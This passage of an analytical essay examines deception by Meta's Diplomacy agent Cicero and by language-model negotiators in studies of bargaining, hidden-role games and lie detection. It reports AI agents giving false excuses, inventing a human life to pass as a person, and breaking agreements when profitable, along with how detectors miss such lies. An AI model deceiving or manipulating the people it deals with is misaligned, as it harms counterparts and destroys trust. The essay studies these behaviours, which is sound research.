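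Zijlstra presumes that Cicero picked up the apology from people, who often say such things after a silence. Cicero would then have been imitating a falsehood rather than planning one. But it was a recurring falsehood about the game that repaired trust and gave Cicero an advantage. Because Zijlstra describes a habit, it fits Park and colleagues' definition better than most of their own examples, which are single incidents. The contradiction filter could not have stopped it, because the filter only compares messages with the orders Cicero plans for the current turn and cannot check statements about what Cicero read or why it acted.

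Zijlstra gives no count of these apologies and was recalling them several years later. A researcher could get a better measure by searching the transcripts for apologies of this kind and checking whether the earlier message had reached Cicero well before the deadline.

### Honest messages, opportunistic play

The writer Gwern, quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, argues that Cicero could deceive people even if every message matched its plan, because "honesty is a system-level property" and a system made of honest parts can still behave deceptively. Gwern suggests that training might have taught Cicero which statements tend to lead to advantageous betrayals later.

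That route seems ruled out, because self-play involved no messages. But the broader argument still holds, because Cicero chooses its requests by how much they are worth to it. Suppose Cicero is Italy and plans a peaceful turn. It could ask Austria to move its army from Trieste to Serbia to fight Turkey, or to keep the army at home. The value function probably gives Italy a higher score when Trieste is empty, so Cicero proposes the move to Serbia, and Austria agrees. On the next turn, attacking Trieste is worth three points more than keeping the peace. Cicero needs a gain of only two thirds of a point to break a clear agreement, so it attacks.

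Cicero sent no false message in this example. It planned peace when it talked about peace, and it attacked because circumstances had changed. But its own request had helped change them, and it favored that request partly because an exposed neighbor improved its position, so to Austria the sequence looks the same as a trap.

The example is invented, and nobody has measured how often Cicero's requests led to attacks on the players who followed them. Researchers could use the transcripts to compare how often Cicero attacked players who had just accepted its requests with how often it attacked players in similar positions who had refused. If it attacked the first group more often, its requests would have worked as traps, whatever it was planning when it made them.

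### Not telling opponents about the AI

Meta's researchers also did not tell people in the league when a particular game included an AI player, although the webDiplomacy site mentioned that some types of games could include one.

In the supplement, Bakhtin and colleagues give two reasons for not telling players that Cicero was an AI. They wanted to see how well it could pass as a human when nobody was looking for a machine. They also expected disclosure to make the evaluation unfair, because people treat programs differently and would try to identify Cicero, either to work with it or against it. Players in an earlier no-press experiment had tried to identify the AI so they could attack it.

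The researchers told all participants only after the experiments that they had played with an AI, so players could not decide in advance whether to spend two hours negotiating with one. The researchers also offered them ways to contact the team and asked for permission to publish their conversations with Cicero.

Later evidence supports the second reason. In the later games where people knew about Cicero, they marked a larger share of their messages to it as lies than of their messages to each other. Full disclosure would almost certainly have changed the result. But the researchers could have told players that every game included an AI without saying which player it was, as they had in the Diplodocus tournament. They could also have asked league members at the start of the season to agree that some games might include an AI. Players would then not have known which games had one, though they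 would have been more suspicious in all of them.

Park and colleagues want laws requiring AI systems to be clearly distinguishable from people, and an unannounced player like Cicero would presumably break such a rule. The supplement mentions disclosure requirements for commercial and political bots as a protection against manipulation. The researchers' position is consistent if a supervised board-game experiment deserves an exception, and the stakes for the players were low. In a Reddit exchange between edwardzachary785, Specialist-Regret241 and MetaAI_Official, one person who had played against Cicero three times discussed the league without complaint. Goff said participants had found it fun, but neither comment is strong evidence of what the players who stayed silent thought.

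The girlfriend message is harder to defend on these grounds. When someone asked where Cicero had been, it invented a human life, which goes further than leaving out that a player is a program. The researchers tried to prevent such inventions, but mainly because Cicero had no facts to base them on. Nobody in the league knew about the AI, so a convincing story about a phone call also kept the experiment secret.

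## What makes a negotiating agent honest

An agent can be honest because it imitates honest people, because honesty improves its score, or because its developers prevent it from lying. Cicero's honesty came mainly from its developers, who tied its messages to its planned orders. Imitation and score were less reliable sources, because the human data contained lies and honesty does not always improve the final score.

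### What an imitator learns from people's lies

A perfect imitation model would lie as often as the people in its data. *It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) measured how often people lied in 12 Diplomacy games by having players mark whether each message they sent was a lie and whether they believed each message they received. Senders marked 842 of 17,289 messages as lies, or 4.9%.

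Wongkamjan and colleagues later sorted these lies by keyword. About a third (286) mentioned moves, 28 professed trust or friendship and 27 were false excuses, but more than half fit none of the categories. A check like Cicero's, which compares messages with planned orders, can catch only lies about moves.

Players were poor at noticing lies. Peskov and colleagues trained a model that predicted lies nearly as well as the players did. Wongkamjan and colleagues later tested that model on 1,000 of the messages. It detected only 17% of the lies, and about three quarters of the messages it flagged as lies were true.

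At a rate of 4.9%, Cicero would have told about 257 lies in its 5,277 league messages, including about 87 that mentioned moves. Based on the developers' tests, an estimated 50 of its messages contradicted its planned orders. That is fewer than 87, but the gap is modest, and the two figures come from different kinds of games and were counted differently. The bigger difference is probably intent, since people choose when to lie, while most of Cicero's contradictions were probably errors by the dialogue model.

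The developers removed likely lies from the data they used to train Cicero to recognize intents, but the dialogue model still learned from almost all the human messages. The anchor policy also learned how often people attack after a friendly conversation, so it reproduces their betrayals. Cicero learned small lies by imitation too, probably including its excuse that it hadn't seen a message in time.

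### When the score rewards honesty

Suppose a lie gains a player g points, the victim finds out with probability p, and the victim's reaction then costs the liar c points. The lie pays on average if

g > p · c.

If the lie gains three points and being discovered loses eight, lying raises the expected score only when the chance of discovery is below 37.5%. Everyone sees the orders at the end of a Diplomacy turn, so a broken promise about moves will almost certainly be discovered. A false excuse is much harder to check. Discovery also does less damage as the game nears its end, because the victim has less time to react. A player who cares only about the score therefore has good reason to keep early promises about moves, but much less reason to keep late ones or to give honest excuses.

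Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, tested how the consequences of being caught breaking an agreement change agents' behavior. They let DeepMind's no-press agents make formal agreements about the next turn. In one version, two agents could agree to a peace contract, which barred each from attacking the other's units or supply centers. In the other, they could agree on the exact orders both would submit.

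To choose exact orders, the agents simulated what might happen under possible deals and looked for a good Nash bargaining solution. This is the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. Maximizing the product favors balanced deals, which the other side is more likely to accept. For example, a deal that gains each side four points has a product of 16, while a deal that gains one side seven points and the other side one point has a product of 7.

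When agreements were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not. Peace contracts alone gave an advantage of up to 56%. The researchers then let some agents break their agreements:

| Agent | What it does after an agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Negotiator | Keeps it | Beats agents that can't negotiate |
| Simple Deviator | Ignores it and plays as usual | Beats Baseline Negotiators |
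| Conditional Deviator | Assumes its partner will keep it and looks for the most profitable move | Wins two to three times as often as Baseline Negotiators |
| Binary Negotiator | Keeps it, but stops dealing with anyone who breaks one | Greatly reduces the Conditional Deviator's advantage or reverses it |
| Sanctioning Agent | Keeps it, but works against anyone who breaks one | Beats Conditional Deviators when Sanctioning Agents are in the majority |

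A Sanctioning Agent that someone has betrayed chooses the move with the highest value of

Vᵢ − α · Vⱼ,

where Vᵢ is its own chance of winning, Vⱼ is the deviator's, and α sets how much it cares about punishment. The researchers set α to 1. Suppose one move gives both players a 20% chance of winning, while another gives the Sanctioning Agent 18% and the deviator 12%. The first move has a value of zero and the second has a value of six points, so the agent gives up two points of its own to take eight from the deviator.

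The researchers also tuned a Learned Deviator to play against six Sanctioning Agents. It keeps its agreements until breaking one would gain it enough and the other players are too weak to retaliate effectively. The best version kept 99.8% of its peace contracts and 99.7% of its agreements on exact orders. It broke peace contracts on turn 82 on average, in games that averaged 101 turns.

The Learned Deviator still won slightly more often than the Sanctioning Agents, by a relative margin of 1.7% with peace contracts and 1.0% with exact orders. If every game had one winner, a 1.7% advantage would mean winning about 14.5% of games instead of 14.2%. Optimizing for score can therefore make an agent almost completely honest, but only if the other players punish broken promises.

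That protection isn't fully stable, because punishing also hurts the agent that does it. A Sanctioning Agent might do better by leaving the punishment to others, and if enough agents did this, agents would again benefit from breaking agreements. Kramár and colleagues suggest that playing repeatedly against the same opponents could help. Their formal contracts also made violations obvious, whereas players can dispute whether someone broke a vague promise in English.

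Cicero mostly did not retaliate, so a game played only by Ciceros would lack retaliation as a deterrent. Its planner also resembles the Conditional Deviator, because it predicts what a partner will do after an agreement and then looks for its own best orders. The main difference is that Cicero's planner applies a small penalty for departing from human play.

Later work with language models also suggests that rewarding success alone can reduce honesty. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B by rewarding it for its bargaining profits, which made it a stronger but less honest bargainer. When buyers and sellers trained together, the outcomes favored sellers, and the two sides ended up with less in total than before training. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) argues that researchers have mostly diagnosed such behavior or changed the model. It instead designs penalties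 that a marketplace operator could impose.

### Rules an agent can ignore

Cicero's developers built their constraint into the steps for writing and filtering its messages. A general language model usually gets its rules as written instructions, which it can fail to follow.

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared what language-model agents said they would do with what they did on the next turn of a game about sustainability. The agents' actions did not match 44% of their declarations when the rules did not permit lying, and 65% when the rules did. Most of the mismatches were bluffs or diversions. Agents broke a peaceful commitment by attacking in only 0.4% to 2% of declarations. Some mismatches may have been honest changes of plan, and Cicero's broken promises are hard to judge for the same reason.

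In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models in single-round games with known payoffs. The models broke public promises in 56.6% of cases, mostly for their own gain. When they broke a promise, their written reasoning usually did not acknowledge it. However, the researchers had assigned the promises, and the models might have kept more promises if they had made them themselves. The games also had no later rounds in which anyone could punish them for breaking a promise.

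A constraint like Cicero's is harder to ignore, but it covers only what its developers thought to check. It also makes messages match the plan, but the plan can still be unfair. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that the same control over messages could help an agent teach someone a skill or defraud them.

### Deceiving and detecting

If a language model can deceive better than it can detect deception, other models will be poor at policing it. The best detector tested in Diplomacy gets much of its information from a planner. Wongkamjan and colleagues use Cicero's value function to calculate a proposal's bait, switch and edge. Suppose Austria promises to support Italy if Italy attacks Munich:

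| Quantity | Comparison | Invented scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bait | Italy attacks or stays home, and Austria keeps its promise | 24% and 20% | 4 points |
| Switch | Italy attacks, and Austria keeps or breaks its promise | 24% and 15% | 9 points |
| Edge | Austria breaks its promise, and Italy attacks or stays home | 23% and 18% for Austria | 5 points |

All three are positive, so the offer is tempting to Italy, dangerous if false and profitable for a dishonest Austria. In the test on 1,000 messages, the ones this detector flagged were nearly always lies, but it missed most of the lies. Correcting errors in how the program had read the proposals raised the share of lies it caught from 24% to 30%.

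The researchers also gave the messages to Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, along with a summary of the board and the orders Cicero expected from the sender. The model flagged 45.5% of all messages as deceptive, but only 9.5% of those were lies, compared with 8% if it had flagged messages at random. It wasn't given the value of the alternatives, which seems to be a more useful clue than the predicted orders. Larger models may do better.

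Games with hidden roles offer a more direct comparison with people. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) had GPT-4o agents play Mafia, in which two secret killers try to avoid being voted out. Another model then read transcripts of these games and of human games, and named two suspects in each. It identified at least one killer in 52.3% of the AI games and 58.6% of the human games. Kao and colleagues conclude that the AI players deceived more effectively.

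The evidence for this is weak. The six-point gap is smaller than its standard error even if the transcripts are treated as independent, which they aren't, because several came from the same game. AI players also wrote about 110 words per message, compared with about six for people, so the conversations given to the detector were very different.

In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) had agents based on Llama 3.2 play 1,100 games of Among Us, which also has secret killers. The killers won more often than the other players, but they mostly gave vague answers and rarely lied outright. More deception did not reliably go with winning. The killers have the easier task because the other players have to agree on whom to vote out, so the killers' wins do not show that the model was better at deceiving than at detecting deception. However,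 Milkowski and Weninger cite earlier work that rated models on both skills and found that reasoning models were often better at deceiving.

In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Four agents talk and then each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food and one is a "death room," but only one agent knows which room is the death room. An agent alone in a food room scores two points, two agents in the same food room score one each, and three or more score nothing. An agent that enters the death room loses a point.

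The informed agent deceived the others in 73% of games, with rates from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for three other models. This count includes agents that stayed silent or agreed to a plan that sent someone to the death room. Under the instructions, the information was secret and every agent was supposed to maximize its score, which may have encouraged silence.

The other agents had trouble recognizing honesty too. At least one entered the death room in 81% of games where the informed agent openly named it, compared with 95% of other games. Agents entered it 44% of the time when they questioned an honest warning and 21% of the time when they did not.

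When the researchers told everyone that one player knew the location, without saying who, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. Someone entered the death room in only one of the 229 games with an honest informed agent. The models could evidently use a warning when they had reason to expect one, so their earlier failures came at least partly from missing context and do not show a fixed inability to distinguish truth from lies.

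These games suggest that current models often deceive and often misjudge what others tell them, but they don't show whether the models are better at deceiving or at judging what they are told. A fair test would have the same model play both roles and compare its results in each role with those of the same human players.

### Does skill in negotiation bring deception?

Cicero is poor evidence that an agent good at negotiating will learn to deceive, though it is sometimes cited as such, because most of its measurable strength came from its orders. No step in its training rewarded useful lies, so even the disputed messages that Park and colleagues describe would not show that better negotiation had led it to deceive.

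Other evidence gives the idea some support. Training made the bargainers in *Used Car Salesbots?* stronger and less honest, and the more capable models within the Claude and GPT families were no less deceptive in *Four Bridges*. *PieArena* (2026) analyzed 3,270 negotiations between language models. The side that lied more got a slightly larger share of the deal, by 1.9 percentage points for each standard deviation in the gap between the two sides' lying rates. A better reputation was associated with a smaller share, by 1.8 points. These are correlations, and a negotiator who gets a larger share of one deal may lose later ones as a result.

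The Learned Deviator became more honest as its developers tuned it to win, because its opponents punished broken agreements. In *Four Bridges*, the informed agent got a food room to itself in 91% of games, with little difference between honest and deceptive behavior. Skill at pursuing a score seems to lead to deception when deception raises the score and nobody punishes it, rather than in all cases.

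To test the broader claim, researchers would need to improve an agent's negotiating without changing its planner, then count how often it lied when it had the opportunity. They would need to do this both with opponents who punish lies and with opponents who do not.

### What honesty costs

Cicero was designed to be honest and did very well, but the Cicero paper reports no test against a version that was free to lie, so its results don't show how much honesty helped or hurt its score. Cicero might have scored more with well-chosen lies, or less because players would have stopped trusting it.

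The version of Cicero without intents or filters scored about the same as the full agent in simulations. This result doesn't show whether deliberate lying would help, because that version's false statements were accidental.

*Four Bridges* offers a more direct measurement. Casey and colleagues used Qwen3.6-27B as the informed agent and made it more honest in two ways. Steering shifts the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty while the model runs. Honesty training instead changes the model beforehand, teaching it to prefer honest answers even when the researchers disturb its input. Each version played 49 games:

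| Version | Deceived others | Got a food room alone | Someone entered the death room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86% | 80% | 92% |
| Steering, weakest | 67% | 76% | 80% |
| Steering, second level | 35% | 71% | 69% |
| Steering, third level | 4% | 35% | 12% |
| Steering, strongest | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| Honesty training | 6% | 37% | 22% |

Honesty lowered the agent's own score here but helped the others. If each agent takes a different room, the informed agent scores two points and the group scores five in total. If everyone avoids the death room and spreads out as well as possible, two agents have to share a room, and the total rises to six. An informed agent with no other advantage would then be alone half the time and average 1.5 points.

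The strongest steering left the agent alone in 27% of games, well below half, so honesty probably doesn't explain the whole loss. The other agents, which used Gemma 4, responded faster and could claim a room before the honest agent. The researchers saw no sign that the changes made the model play worse, but could not rule it out.

The honest frontier models in the main experiment suffered no such disadvantage, apparently because the others often ignored their warnings, and an honest message that nobody acts on doesn't hurt the sender. In Diplomacy, though, being believed can also help the sender, because partners need to trust each other's promises to coordinate an attack. The disadvantage found in *Four Bridges* therefore can't be generalized to Cicero.

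The agents of Kramár and colleagues are closer to Cicero's situation. They gave up a lot by keeping agreements when the other players were trusting, but almost nothing when the others punished violations.

A proper test of Cicero would need a version that can lie well. Its planner could pick the real orders as before, while the dialogue model received several false plans as well as the true one. The value filter would choose among the resulting messages without checking that they matched the real orders. This version would also need to estimate how much a discovered lie would hurt it later, or it would lie too often and make honesty look better than it is.

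Both versions would have to play against people, who can resent a lie and warn others about it. If their scores varied as much as Cicero's, detecting a three-point difference would take about 1,100 games per version, compared with the 40 Cicero played in the league. In some of those games, the same players would need to meet again under stable names, because the league's anonymity let a liar start each game with a clean reputation.
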